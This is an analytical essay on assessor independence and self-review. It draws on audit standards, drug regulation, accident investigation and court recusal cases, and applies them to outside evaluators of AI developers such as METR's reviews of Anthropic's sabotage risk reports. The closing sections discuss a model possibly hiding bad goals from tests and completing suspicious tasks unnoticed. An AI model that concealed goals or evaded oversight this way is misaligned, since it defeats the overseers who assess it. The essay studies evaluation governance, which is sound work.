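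That depends on where the money went. If the department paid people who had already found work because its wage records were out of date, the second clerk is irrelevant, and keeping the adviser off the audit team should be enough. If thieves redirected payments by changing bank details, the auditors must decide whether her recommendation was inadequate or the clerks confirmed changes without looking at them, and the second finding would reflect much better on the auditor's office.

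In the second situation, Joe and Vandervelde's results suggest that a different team from the same office would be a weak safeguard. GAO treats even separate offices under common control as a single audit organisation. It would be better for another audit organisation to examine the control over bank details while the state auditor investigates everything else. GAO suggests a similar division for recurring audits when an auditor's earlier work affects only some areas.

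The auditor may not know which situation it is in when it accepts the job, since the audit is meant to find out. GAO requires auditors to reassess threats when they learn new facts, so the office may have to bring in another organisation halfway through. If it can't find one, GAO's general rule is that it should end the audit. An AI evaluator would face the same uncertainty in September, before anyone had established whether the attacker got through the filter or around it.

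The office would normally have to decline the audit if the adviser had written the program that approves claims and it was still in use during the period under audit. It would also have to decline if she had voted to launch the system as a member of the project's management committee, even if she had never worked on the code.

State law might, however, require the auditor both to take that seat on the committee and to carry out the audit. GAO accepts that government auditors sometimes have no choice, but it requires them to disclose the threat to their independence that they could not remove and to qualify the usual statement that their audit complied with the standards. The legislature would then know about the conflict but could not tell how much it had affected the findings.

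## Regulators: separating approval from later investigation

Like the state auditor who must both vote on a project and audit it, a drug regulator must both decide whether a drug can go on sale and investigate problems that appear later. If the drug seems to cause heart attacks, the regulator must decide whether to withdraw it, and may find that its own reviewers missed something. It can't refuse either job, but it can assign them to different staff, or legislators can move one of them to another body.

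| What needs approval | Who advises beforehand | Who approves | Who investigates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the United States | The drug regulator's staff | The regulator's approval office | The regulator's safety office, though the approval office has the final say |
| Medicines in the EU | Experts chosen by the European Medicines Agency | The European Commission, after the agency gives its opinion | The agency's own committees |
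| Aircraft in the United States | The aviation regulator, which agrees with the manufacturer how to test the design | The aviation regulator, partly through the manufacturer's employees | A separate accident board |
| Higher-risk medical devices in the EU | Consultants, who must be independent of the certifier | A private certifier | National authorities, while the certifier continues to check the manufacturer |

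### The Vioxx dispute

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one office that approves drugs and another that looks for harm once patients are taking them. In 2004 the safety office could investigate a drug but not act against it. Its staff sent their findings to the approval office, which decided whether to warn doctors or withdraw the drug. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of a report on how the agency monitors drugs, found that the safety office's only formal power was to excuse companies from some reporting rules.

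That year the painkiller Vioxx became a public scandal. Graham (2004), an associate director in the safety office, described the case to a Senate committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*. In November 2000 a trial by the manufacturer, Merck, had found that a high dose of Vioxx raised the risk of a heart attack fivefold compared with naproxen, another painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. About 18 months later FDA added the risk to the drug's label, but not to the warnings section.

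Graham then spent nearly three years on a larger study with Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider in California. Compared with patients on Celebrex, Vioxx's leading competitor, those on a high dose of Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden death, and those on a low dose had 1.5 times the risk. In August 2004 he prepared to tell a conference that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose. By his account, the head of the approval office suggested that he change this conclusion because the FDA was not considering such a warning. His own managers threatened to stop him from presenting the work. On 22 September a senior manager from the safety office called the study "a scientific rumor", and eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx.

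Graham blamed the FDA's structure, in which the people who had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. He said they usually responded to bad news with denial. His 20 years at the agency make him a valuable witness, but he was also a party to the dispute, because managers had resisted his study. FDA officials rejected his account and credited the withdrawal to long-term trials that the agency had required.

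Even if Graham's account is entirely accurate, self-review cannot fully explain the pressure he faced. The managers in his own office had not approved Vioxx, yet they pressured him as much as the approval office did. Graham thought they saw their job as pleasing the approval office, and a separate office achieves little if its managers defer to the one that approved the drug.

The approval office may also have had honest doubts. According to the Institute of Medicine, most of the office's reviewers were physicians trained to analyse randomised trials, and they often considered other evidence "soft". Graham had studied patients whose doctors had chosen their drugs, so the patients on Vioxx might have differed from those on Celebrex in other ways. A reviewer who had never worked on Vioxx could have raised the same objection.

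Graham also complained that FDA demanded too much proof of harm. Before approval, a company must usually show with 95% confidence that its drug works, which protects patients. But if the agency demands the same confidence that a drug is dangerous, a harmful drug can stay on the market. For example, suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 1 in 1,000 a year to 2 in 1,000. If 5,000 people take it for a year and 5,000 take a placebo, about ten people in the first group and five in the second should have heart attacks. Chance alone would split 15 heart attacks at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the trial would fall far short of the standard.

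He compared the FDA's rule to refusing to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain is at least 95%. The comparison is loose because a significance test does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous. But he was right that small studies often miss serious risks. An independent safety office that applied the same standard would miss them too.

### A seat on the approval team

After Vioxx, many critics wanted a separate drug safety centre, or even a separate agency. Citeline's *Drug safety monitoring* describes an earlier article in the medical journal JAMA, which pointed out that news of serious side effects can be unwelcome to the division that approved the drug. The article also noted that outside consultants had already called for independent safety monitoring in 1993.

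The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed FDA at the agency's own request and confirmed much of the criticism. Staff in the safety office told investigators that their questions to the approval office often disappeared into a "black hole". The safety office had changed leaders eight times in ten years. It was also short of money, because from 1992 to 2002 the law barred FDA from using drug companies' fees to monitor drugs after approval. GAO found that the safety office's managers did not systematically track what happened to their staff's recommendations.

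The Institute of Medicine still advised against a separate centre, because it would lose the knowledge that reviewers gain from following a drug's trials for years. Janet Woodcock, then a senior FDA official, made the same objection, according to The Tan Sheet's *Drug Safety Review Needs Continued Input From OND Experts*. The Institute's 2007 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, instead recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that a member of the safety office join the team reviewing each new drug.

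Before the change, a safety officer who investigated a drug usually had no earlier opinion of it to defend. Under the second part of the Institute's recommendation, she would comment on the safety evidence before approval and recommend how to monitor the drug after approval. If patients were later harmed, she might be in the awkward position of judging whether her own monitoring plan had been adequate. The Institute thought it more important that she understand the drug's benefits, since critics considered the safety staff too cautious. The approval office would still decide whether to approve the drug, so she would have less at stake than the reviewers who made that decision.

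FDA adopted part of the plan. The two offices reached an agreement in June 2008, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Finds Continued Need for FDA Drug Postmarket Safety Oversight Improvement* (2009). FDA's text of the agreement gives them equal responsibility for resolving significant safety problems and deciding what action to take. FDA's *Changing the Future of Drug Safety* (2009) reports that the offices held 82 joint safety meetings in 2008 and that every division of the approval office now had a deputy director for safety.

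The two offices were equal on paper, but not immediately in practice. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) reports interviews with 52 of their employees. Most thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006, but most of the interviewees from the safety office said that the approval office's view still carried more weight. FDA had transferred only one power to the safety office, concerning reviews before approval. The agency planned to transfer two more, both over studies of drugs already on sale, but had set no date. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and the staff of a weaker office may be quick to feel overlooked, but the slow transfer of powers makes their complaint more credible.

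Sharing the work also required more people. The National Academies, the Institute's parent body, said that involving safety staff earlier in reviews took a lot of labour and resources. The safety office grew from 114 to 193 employees after the 2008 financial year began, and an internal review suggested that it might need more than twice as many by 2011.

It is hard to tell whether the agreement made patients safer, because Congress had strengthened FDA's powers only months earlier. Between March and December 2008 the agency used those powers to order safety studies for 29 newly approved drugs, studies that companies would previously have done voluntarily. It also ordered new safety labelling for eight classes of drug and three individual drugs. The approval office could have done all of this without sharing authority.

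### Advice on a trial and judgement of its results

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gets involved much earlier, since a company can ask it how to design a trial before spending money on one. A working party of 24 experts appoints two members to lead on the question, and each assembles a team and writes a report. The working party then drafts the advice, and the agency's medicines committee adopts it. When the company later applies to sell the medicine, the committee appoints two lead evaluators, who assess the results separately before the committee votes.

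The same person can advise a company on how to test a drug and later evaluate that drug. An expert might tell a company that six months is long enough to test an arthritis drug. If the company runs a six-month trial, the drug seems to work, and the expert is then appointed to lead the evaluation, she has to decide whether six months was long enough.

The European Ombudsman's July 2019 *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* examines how often the same experts advised on a medicine and later evaluated it. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two lead evaluators had also led the advice on the same medicine. In one case each year, both had. About a fifth of the working party's members also sat on the medicines committee. EMA already used different employees for advice and evaluation, but it did not apply the same rule to its outside experts.

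EMA defended the overlap by arguing that rare diseases may have only a handful of qualified experts, so keeping advisers out of the evaluation could leave it to people who know less. The agency also said that early contact gives evaluators an overview of a product and lets them work faster, according to the Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement*. Even the European Patients' Forum, which in principle wanted different experts to advise and evaluate, thought that complete separation could make both the advice and the evaluation worse.

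EMA also argued that no single person decides whether to recommend a medicine. The Ombudsman replied that the lead evaluators write the reports the committee discusses, so they can strongly influence the debate. Köllner makes the same point about patent examiners who prepare a case for colleagues new to it. The committee sometimes disagrees with the lead evaluators, so their influence has limits. The Ombudsman's decision is based on the risk of bias and on how the arrangement looks to the public, and does not identify any medicine that the overlap affected.

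In November 2019 EMA agreed to change its procedures. According to Mezher (2019), in *EMA to Implement Ombudsman’s Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*, it promised to:

- keep the lead advisers on a medicine from leading its evaluation as far as possible
- ensure that at least one lead evaluator had no prominent role in the advice, even in exceptional cases
- publish a log of the advice with the lead advisers' names

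This rule is less strict than the European Patent Office's, which requires a majority of newcomers. It also covers only prominent roles, so an expert who had only served on an adviser's team could apparently still lead the evaluation. But it keeps scarce experts available, and the log lets outsiders see who did what.

### Why advised companies do better

EMA told the Ombudsman that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. The 25% includes the companies that followed the advice, so the gap between them and the other applicants must be wider than ten points. If half of all applicants followed the advice, 35% of the others would have failed.

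This gap could arise because EMA goes easy on trials it helped to design, or because its advice leads to better trials, as intended. For example, if EMA persuades a company to measure how long patients survive as well as whether a tumour shrinks, the company will have stronger evidence when it applies.

Some weak drugs will also drop out before anyone evaluates them. A company that planned a six-month trial might learn from EMA that it needs two years of data, run the longer trial, and discover that the drug stops working after a year. If the company then never applies for approval, the advice has prevented a rejection without making any evaluator more lenient. Companies that follow advice may also be richer or more experienced than those that don't, and would have done better anyway.

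Evaluators could also widen the gap in approval rates by judging a trial too harshly when the company ignored their advice, just as managers in the hiring experiments marked down employees they had not wanted. This would have the same effect on the approval figures as favouring companies that followed advice.

A more informative study would look only at companies that followed the advice, and compare those whose lead evaluator had also been an adviser with those whose evaluators were new to the medicine. The overlap arises in only about a tenth of evaluations, so the study would need many years of data. Experts may also have been scarcest for the most unusual drugs, which are harder to judge. As with the patent panels, a higher approval rate would not by itself show bias, so researchers would also have to check whether the approved medicines later needed more warnings or withdrawals.

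### Aducanumab

EMA's advisers help design a trial before anyone knows the results. FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, went further. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, then concluded from fuller data that one of them had worked. FDA staff worked with the company to interpret the results and to write a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The advisers were not persuaded, but FDA approved the drug in 2021.

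A congressional investigation reported in 2022 that the collaboration had been unusually close and that FDA had not properly recorded all its contacts with Biogen. Nobody can judge how far advice influenced an approval without knowing what the advice was, so a log like EMA's would have helped.

Close collaboration does not prove that the approval was wrong. The staff may have understood the data better because they had worked through it with the company. But they had also helped write the argument for the drug, so they had more to defend than an expert who had only recommended a longer trial. They were like an auditor who drafts the accounts with the finance director and then gives an opinion on them. A reviewer who had not taken part in the collaboration could have checked their reading of the trials, though learning the data would have taken some weeks.

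### A separate accident board and the 737 MAX

In 1974 Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Department of Transportation, which contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies that aircraft designs are safe. The NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it has no power to impose them. The FDA's safety office also lacked that power in 2004. But the NTSB publishes its own findings, whereas Graham's managers at the FDA had not cleared his Vioxx paper for publication even after a journal accepted it.

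The Boeing 737 MAX shows why an aviation regulator should not investigate alone. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the design and delegated parts of that work to Boeing employees. Any full investigation had to cover whether the FAA had understood the software and whether it had delegated too much. If the FAA had investigated alone, it would have been judging its own decisions.

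The crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so those countries led the investigations and the NTSB took part for the United States. The NTSB had not certified the aircraft, and in 2019 it criticized the certification by recommending that the FAA re-examine the assumptions manufacturers make about how pilots respond when several alarms go off at once.

The board's independence did not extend to the more urgent decision of whether the aircraft should keep flying during the investigation. In the United States, that decision belonged to the FAA, which had certified the aircraft. The second crash came less than five months after the first, before the investigators had finished. Moving the investigation to another body therefore leaves the certifier to judge its own work during the period when a quick reversal could save the most lives.

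The NTSB also needs help from the people it investigates. It invites the manufacturer's engineers and FAA staff, who know the aircraft, to help establish the facts, but excludes them from the analysis and from writing the conclusions. This gives the board much of the knowledge it would otherwise lack as a separate body, though the engineers can still influence which facts it notices. An AI evaluator could likewise help establish the facts in a later investigation of a model it had tested.

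### Certifiers that may not give advice

In the EU, a manufacturer of higher-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, needs a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company that a national authority has approved for the work. EU law on AI uses bodies of the same kind. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, but may not hire it to consult on the design of the device it is assessing. The notified body can say that a valve fails a durability requirement, but should not tell the manufacturer how to redesign the valve.

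ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for bodies that certify management systems, similarly bans them from advising on the systems they certify. For example, a body that certifies a hospital's quality procedures may not also sell advice on writing them. The standard recognises a two-year gap as a way to deal with advice that individual auditors gave in the past. Under that approach, an auditor who advised the hospital in 2024 and then joined the certifier could not audit the hospital until 2026.

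Much of the burden of these bans falls on the manufacturer, which must pay a consultant to fix the problem as well as a certifier to find it. The consultant may take weeks to work out what the certifier already knew. The bans are also hard to apply in borderline cases, since a clear explanation of why a valve failed may come close to saying how to fix it. The two-year period, like the fixed periods in company audit, may end while the auditor's procedures are still in use.

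As in company audit, a ban on advice doesn't address earlier approvals, because the same notified body inspects the manufacturer in later years and decides whether to renew the certificate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. The French regulator exposed the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures. The case shows that a certifier that gives no advice can still miss a serious problem at repeated inspections, but it doesn't show that self-review was to blame, because the company deliberately deceived its certifier.

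### Looking for an effect in drug withdrawals

Drug withdrawals seem to offer a way to test separation, since countries have organised drug approval and monitoring differently. According to the JAMA article that Citeline describes, the United Kingdom used separate offices for approving and monitoring drugs. Abraham and Davis, cited by the Institute of Medicine, found that before 1992 the United States had half as many withdrawals as the United Kingdom.

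That could mean either that the separate British office was more willing to withdraw dangerous drugs or that Britain had approved more of them in the first place. Abraham and Davis preferred the second explanation because the FDA took longer over its reviews, but a count of withdrawals cannot distinguish between the two.

The numbers are also very small, with only 15 American drugs accounting for all the withdrawals between 1985 and 2000. Withdrawals fell from 4.39% of drugs in 1985–1988 to 1.56% in 1993–1996, then rose to 5.34% in 1997–2000. A few unlucky approvals could produce swings of this size. A reform that halved the number of serious mistakes might not show up in these figures for a decade.

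The time between the first good evidence of harm and the regulator's response would be a better measure. The Institute of Medicine suggests that the timeliness of a withdrawal may matter more than the withdrawal itself. Researchers could also count new warnings, which are much more common than withdrawals. They could compare drugs whose original reviewers still worked at FDA with drugs whose reviewers had left. There should be enough of both, because attrition among FDA's medical officers and similar staff was 10.5% between 1998 and 2000, about twice the rate at the National Institutes of Health. If commitment to the original approval delays action, warnings should come sooner after the reviewers leave, as write-offs did when senior managers left the Californian banks. If the reviewers' knowledge of the drug matters more, warnings should come later.

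## Courts: when earlier involvement disqualifies a judge

Courts must decide whether a particular judge may hear a particular case without waiting for better data on drug withdrawals. Judges have therefore had to decide which kinds of earlier involvement disqualify someone, usually without knowing whether that person was biased. Their rulings forbid less than the rules for company auditors, and their reasoning provides a fairly short test that also suits other assessors.

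### Advising on a rule and then judging it

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to an impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995) concerned a dispute over milk quotas. In 1987 Luxembourg's government drafted a regulation that would set quotas for past and future years. It sent the draft to the Conseil d'Etat, a 21-member council that advised on legislation. The council's president warned that only a statute could change the rules for past years, and the council then drafted one.

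Eleven of the council's members also formed a committee that judged complaints against government decisions. Procola, a dairy association, faced a fine of about 4.5 million francs for overproduction. It asked the committee to annul its quotas, partly because they applied to past years. The committee ruled against Procola, and four of the five members who heard the case had worked on the council's opinion and the statute.

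Luxembourg's government reasonably argued that the committee had no power to overrule a statute, so it would have had to dismiss the complaint whoever sat on it. All nine European judges nevertheless found a breach of Article 6. They held that Procola had legitimate grounds to fear that the four members felt bound by their earlier opinion, and that this doubt was enough, "however slight its justification". They did not find that anyone had actually been biased. They also refused to refund the fine, because they saw no causal link between the breach and Procola's defeat. The answer was less obvious than the unanimous judgment suggests, because the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the court did, had found no breach by nine votes to six.

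Luxembourg later left the council with its advisory role and set up separate administrative courts. In *De Haan v. the Netherlands* (1997), a simpler case, the European Court of Human Rights found another breach because a judge had presided over an objection to a decision for which he was responsible.

### When the advice concerned something else

The Netherlands and France also had councils that both advised and judged. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kleyn and Others v. the Netherlands* (2003) arose from a freight railway between Rotterdam and the German border. In 1991 and 1992 the Dutch Council of State advised on a bill on how the government should plan large roads and railways. It suggested that the bill name this railway's start and end points. Ministers later fixed the exact route, and people with homes and businesses along it appealed to the council's judicial division.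 The president of the three-judge bench that heard the appeals had taken part in advising on the bill.

The court ruled by twelve votes to five that there was no breach, because the advice and the appeals did not involve "the same case" or "the same decision". The council had commented on the planning procedure and the two ends of the line, but not on whose land the track should cross.

Judge Ress, who agreed with the result, tried to define when two matters are the same. He thought the facts must be more or less the same and the legal questions identical, and that one could also ask whether the parties were the same. In *Kleyn* all three differed. He added that the distinction between advising on a law and judging its application becomes artificial if the law is specific enough, as would have happened if the bill had listed every field on the route.

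Judge Thomassen, dissenting, found the majority's test too narrow. It came from cases in which one judge had handled the same proceedings at two stages, and she thought a council that routinely combined both roles needed closer scrutiny. Her best argument was that the council did not tell people in advance who would hear their appeal or what those judges had advised on. Without that information, a party could hardly object, yet the council checked for conflicts only when a party raised one. Even the majority doubted this precaution.

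The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sacilor Lormines v. France* (2006) was less clear-cut. The ground had sunk above old iron mines in Lorraine, and officials ordered the company that had run the mines to pay for experts and monitoring. In September 1997, at a minister's request, one division of the French Conseil d'Etat gave an opinion on how far officials could impose duties on mine operators. The company then challenged the orders against it before the judicial division of the same body, and lost in 2000.

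The opinion and the judgment both dealt with officials' powers over closed mines after a law of 1994. The court accepted that the legal questions were related, but held unanimously that advising and then judging had not breached Article 6. The opinion had discussed the law in general terms, whereas the case concerned one company's mines. There was also no evidence that the judges had helped to adopt the opinion. This seems important because the overlap in subject matter was much greater than in the Dutch case. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the Convention only prevents the same person from dealing with the same case or decision in both roles.

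The company won on a different ground, by four votes to three. While one of the judges was deliberating on its case, the government was considering him for a senior post in the ministry the company was fighting. Under the accountants' code this is a self-interest threat, and it would have existed even if the Conseil d'Etat had never given advice.

The company had also cited a French ruling that is closer to auditing. In 2000 the Conseil d'Etat held that the Court of Audit, a state audit body that also acts as a court, could not impartially judge a matter it had already discussed in its public report. The French government replied that the audit body had taken a position on the facts, while the 1997 opinion addressed only a point of law. The distinction is sensible because many cases can raise the same point of law, but a finding about what one person did with public money largely decides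 that person's case.

### What American courts allow

American courts start by presuming that officials are honest. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board was investigating Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, for offences that included practising under a false name. The board heard witnesses in a closed session, then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the second hearing because it reasoned that the board could not fairly judge charges that came from its own investigation.

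The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Someone who objects to such an arrangement must show that it creates too great a risk of bias, given "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". Having seen the evidence before is not enough. The justices pointed out that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may also preside over the trial. A warrant requires only good reason to suspect someone, so the judge has not yet decided whether guilt has been proven. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* gives this decision as the main reason lawyers have long accepted that one federal agency may investigate, charge and judge.

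The presumption of honesty is a weak answer to the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe. The U.S. Supreme Court also mentioned an aviation board that blamed a pilot for a crash in its accident report and then heard his appeal against the suspension of his rating. An appeal court had allowed this. The board may have been sincere both times, but the pilot had to persuade it that its own published report was wrong.

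Lower courts had been stricter about people who changed roles. In one case, a trade commissioner had earlier been counsel to a Senate subcommittee that investigated many of the same facts. In another, a member of the SEC had worked on the investigation as an employee. The Supreme Court said these cases were different from Larkin's, without deciding whether they had been decided correctly.

The U.S. Supreme Court directly considered a judge's own earlier role in a case in 2016. During a murder trial in the 1980s, a Philadelphia prosecutor asked her superiors for permission to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Ronald Castille, the district attorney, wrote on her memo, "Approved to proceed on the death penalty." Almost three decades later, a lower court found that the prosecutor had suppressed evidence and overturned the sentence. Castille, by then chief justice of Pennsylvania,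 refused to step aside, and his court reinstated the death sentence.

SCOTUSblog's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) records that the US Supreme Court ruled against Castille's participation by five votes to three. A judge must not sit if he or she had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the same defendant's case. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rejects several excuses that an auditor might also offer:

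- **It took only a few minutes.** Pennsylvania argued that Castille had merely read a memo of a page and a half. But nobody could have sought the death penalty without his approval, and when he ran for judicial office he had claimed credit for sending 45 people to death row.
- **It was long ago.** The majority thought a judge could still want to protect the result of a decision made decades earlier.
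- **Other people voted too.** Castille's vote may not have been decisive, but he could have persuaded his colleagues. Köllner makes the same objection to patent opposition panels.

Castille had decided that the crime justified seeking a death sentence, which was not quite the question in 2012, and nothing indicated that he knew about the suppressed evidence. Under Judge Ress's definition, he might have been free to hear the case. But the majority noted that he would have found it hard not to see the lower court's findings as criticism of his former office and his own leadership. An evaluator's director would be in much the same position if an investigation criticised tests that her staff had run without her knowledge.

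The ruling covers only former prosecutors, and SCOTUSblog's *Another step toward constitutionalizing recusal obligations* describes it as new but narrow.

### Keeping investigators out of the decision

The Constitution may allow an agency to both investigate and judge a case, but Congress requires most federal agencies to divide these roles among their staff. Under section 554(d) of title 5 of the US Code, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part in the decision or advise on it, or do so in a factually related case. For example, an employee who investigates a company for false advertising may not help decide that case, and probably may not help decide one against a shop that repeated the advertisement. She may still appear as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings, where the company can answer her.

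The section has three exceptions. The first is for applications for initial licences, so an engineer who examined a new applicant's plans may advise on whether to approve them. The second is for certain cases about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers. The third is for the agency itself and the members who head it, who have the most power over the case, so commissioners can approve charges and later rule on them. Wisconsin's medical board went further than the section after the lower court's ruling, by giving each new case to one member to investigate and keeping the other members out of the investigation.

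The section keeps people who investigated first from influencing the decision. It does not cover the reverse order, in which someone approves a product and later investigates it.

### Four questions

No court uses exactly this checklist, but the main cases turn on four questions.

| Case | Was it the same question? | Did the same person take part? | Was that part significant? | Had that person already expressed a view? | Could the judge sit? |
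|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Procola* | Yes, whether quotas could cover past years | Yes, four of five judges | Yes, they helped draft the statute | Yes | No |
| *Kleyn* | No, planning procedure and then route | Yes, at least one of three | Only on the procedure | Not on the route | Yes |
| *Sacilor Lormines* | Related, but general and then specific | No evidence of it | Does not arise | Only the institution had, on the law | Yes, as far as the advice was concerned |
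| *Withrow* | Same facts, but suspicion and then proof | Yes | Yes | Only that there was a case to answer | Yes |
| *Williams* | Same prosecution, but a different issue | Yes | Yes, his consent was essential | Yes, that a death sentence was worth seeking | No |

In the French mining case, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that detailed knowledge of a file does not in itself make a judge partial, and that a preliminary analysis need not determine the final one. The two systems differ in who gets the benefit of the doubt, which the table does not show. In *Procola* a slight doubt was enough to disqualify the judges, whereas Larkin had to overcome a presumption in the board's favour.

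### The March evaluation under this test

In the September investigation of the AI model, the evaluator's lead has not previously judged how the attacker reached the customers' files, although her view of the filter could still affect how she reads the logs. She has already expressed a view on whether release was reasonable, and her reliance on the March tests implied a view on whether they were adequate.

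The auditor might say that her part was not significant because the developer was free to ignore her. That would distinguish her from Castille, whose consent the prosecutors needed, but not from the Luxembourg councillors, who had also only given advice. Under the European approach, she should leave those two questions to someone else. The American cases are less clear, because she was never a prosecutor and *Withrow* allows a good deal of overlap between roles.

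A colleague who joined the evaluator in June would pass the test on every question, since she took no part in the March work. The accountants' code, which also counts colleagues' earlier work, is stricter and seems the better guide for a small evaluator. A new employee whose director approved the March report has more reason to be careful than a French judge whose colleagues in another division once gave a general opinion. Section 554(d) suggests that the lead herself could explain the March tests to the investigators as a witness, without helping to write their conclusions.

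The analogy is limited because a judge's ruling binds the parties, while an auditor usually only reports. The developer can reject the September report, and a second evaluator can repeat the work. This is a reason to accept milder remedies for auditors, such as disclosing the earlier work or handing over part of the investigation. But courts have protections that most audits lack. Larkin's lawyer attended the closed sessions and could have contested the evidence at the later hearing, and the Supreme Court relied partly on this when it let the board continue. The customers whose files the attacker copied would have no chance to question the evaluator. If the developer could not resume selling the model until the evaluator cleared it, the report would bind the developer almost as a judgment does, and the milder remedies would be harder to defend.

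## How evaluators of AI developers become involved before they assess

Pennsylvania's supreme court could have decided the Williams case without Chief Justice Castille, but an AI developer that wants an outside investigation has fewer people to choose from. The people who know its systems best have often learned about them by testing, reviewing or helping to improve them.

An evaluator can become involved just by being present. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Evaluators in this position can observe a model during training and follow the decisions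 about releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If one of those decisions turns out badly in 2027, METR may have been present when Anthropic made it. METR had also worked with Anthropic before, testing its monitoring in March and reviewing several of its risk reports.

### Comments on a draft, then a review of the revision

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report in response and sent the new version on 3 March. The next day METR submitted a review of each version for Anthropic to clear.

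The original version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists eight significant issues and 15 minor ones. The updated version lists six and nine. One significant issue that METR dropped concerned Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. In its draft, Anthropic had focused mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, and METR objected that such goals could also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR changed its verdict on the argument from "mostly agree" to "agree". METR still concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

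The argument may simply have improved, as comments on a draft are meant to achieve. But METR had asked for the changes, and an assessor is likely to think well of a revision that follows its advice. Six significant issues remained, which suggests that METR did not accept the new version uncritically.

METR changed some of its opinions because of information that readers cannot see. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of detail about this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared more results and described a human review. METR also had a minor complaint about an unexplained change in how often the model refused to help with safety research. It dropped this complaint because Anthropic privately gave an explanation, which may well be a good one but which outsiders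 cannot check.

METR noticed a related problem in Anthropic's own evidence, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

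METR's own exchange with Anthropic had a similar asymmetry. A developer will naturally respond to an evaluator's criticisms but not to points of agreement, so private correspondence will tend to remove more objections than it adds, even if everyone is honest. METR describes its updates as "mostly subtractive". However, Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed, which made METR slightly more doubtful about the other experiments.

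### Publishing the first opinion

When METR (2026) released these reviews in March, it recommended that readers refer to the original. METR (2026) gave the same advice in May about a second pair of reviews, which covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its original review, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this argument. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

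Publishing the original is a good safeguard because readers can see what METR thought of the draft, which criticisms later disappeared, and whether the revision deserved the better verdict. They can also find small changes in tone that they would have no reason to notice from the update alone. In the original March review, METR judged that Opus 4.6 differed enough from its predecessor, in scale and training, that the older model's behaviour offered no strong assurance about the new one. In the update, METR described the differences as only "plausibly" large enough.

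But the original already reflects much of the private correspondence, including the reduced complaint about the scan, so it does not record METR's first thoughts. METR marks these places, so readers know that an opinion changed, though not always why. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the March reviews. It did not do so, and METR changed only the wording of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. Still, readers cannot tell what would have happened to a much harsher review. By October, Anthropic had given up any veto over the findings of METR's embedded team, according to CNA.

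Publishing both versions also doesn't help when an evaluator relies on its own earlier measurements. In March, METR relied partly on its estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete, an estimate it had not made for the review. In May, its own tests were one of its main reasons for accepting a conclusion that Anthropic had failed to support. If those tests had missed an important ability, METR would have had to find fault with its own work to discover that the conclusion was wrong. METR was in the same position as the auditor in GAO's example, who had prepared the original data.

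The earlier work also made METR better informed, since its May review used confidential information from a previous review. It did not make METR noticeably deferential, because METR criticised Anthropic's evidence more harshly in May than in March. This comparison is limited evidence, though, because the two reviews dealt with different arguments. METR had also already criticised Anthropic in March for relying on a staff survey, so its criticism of survey evidence in May was consistent with its earlier view.

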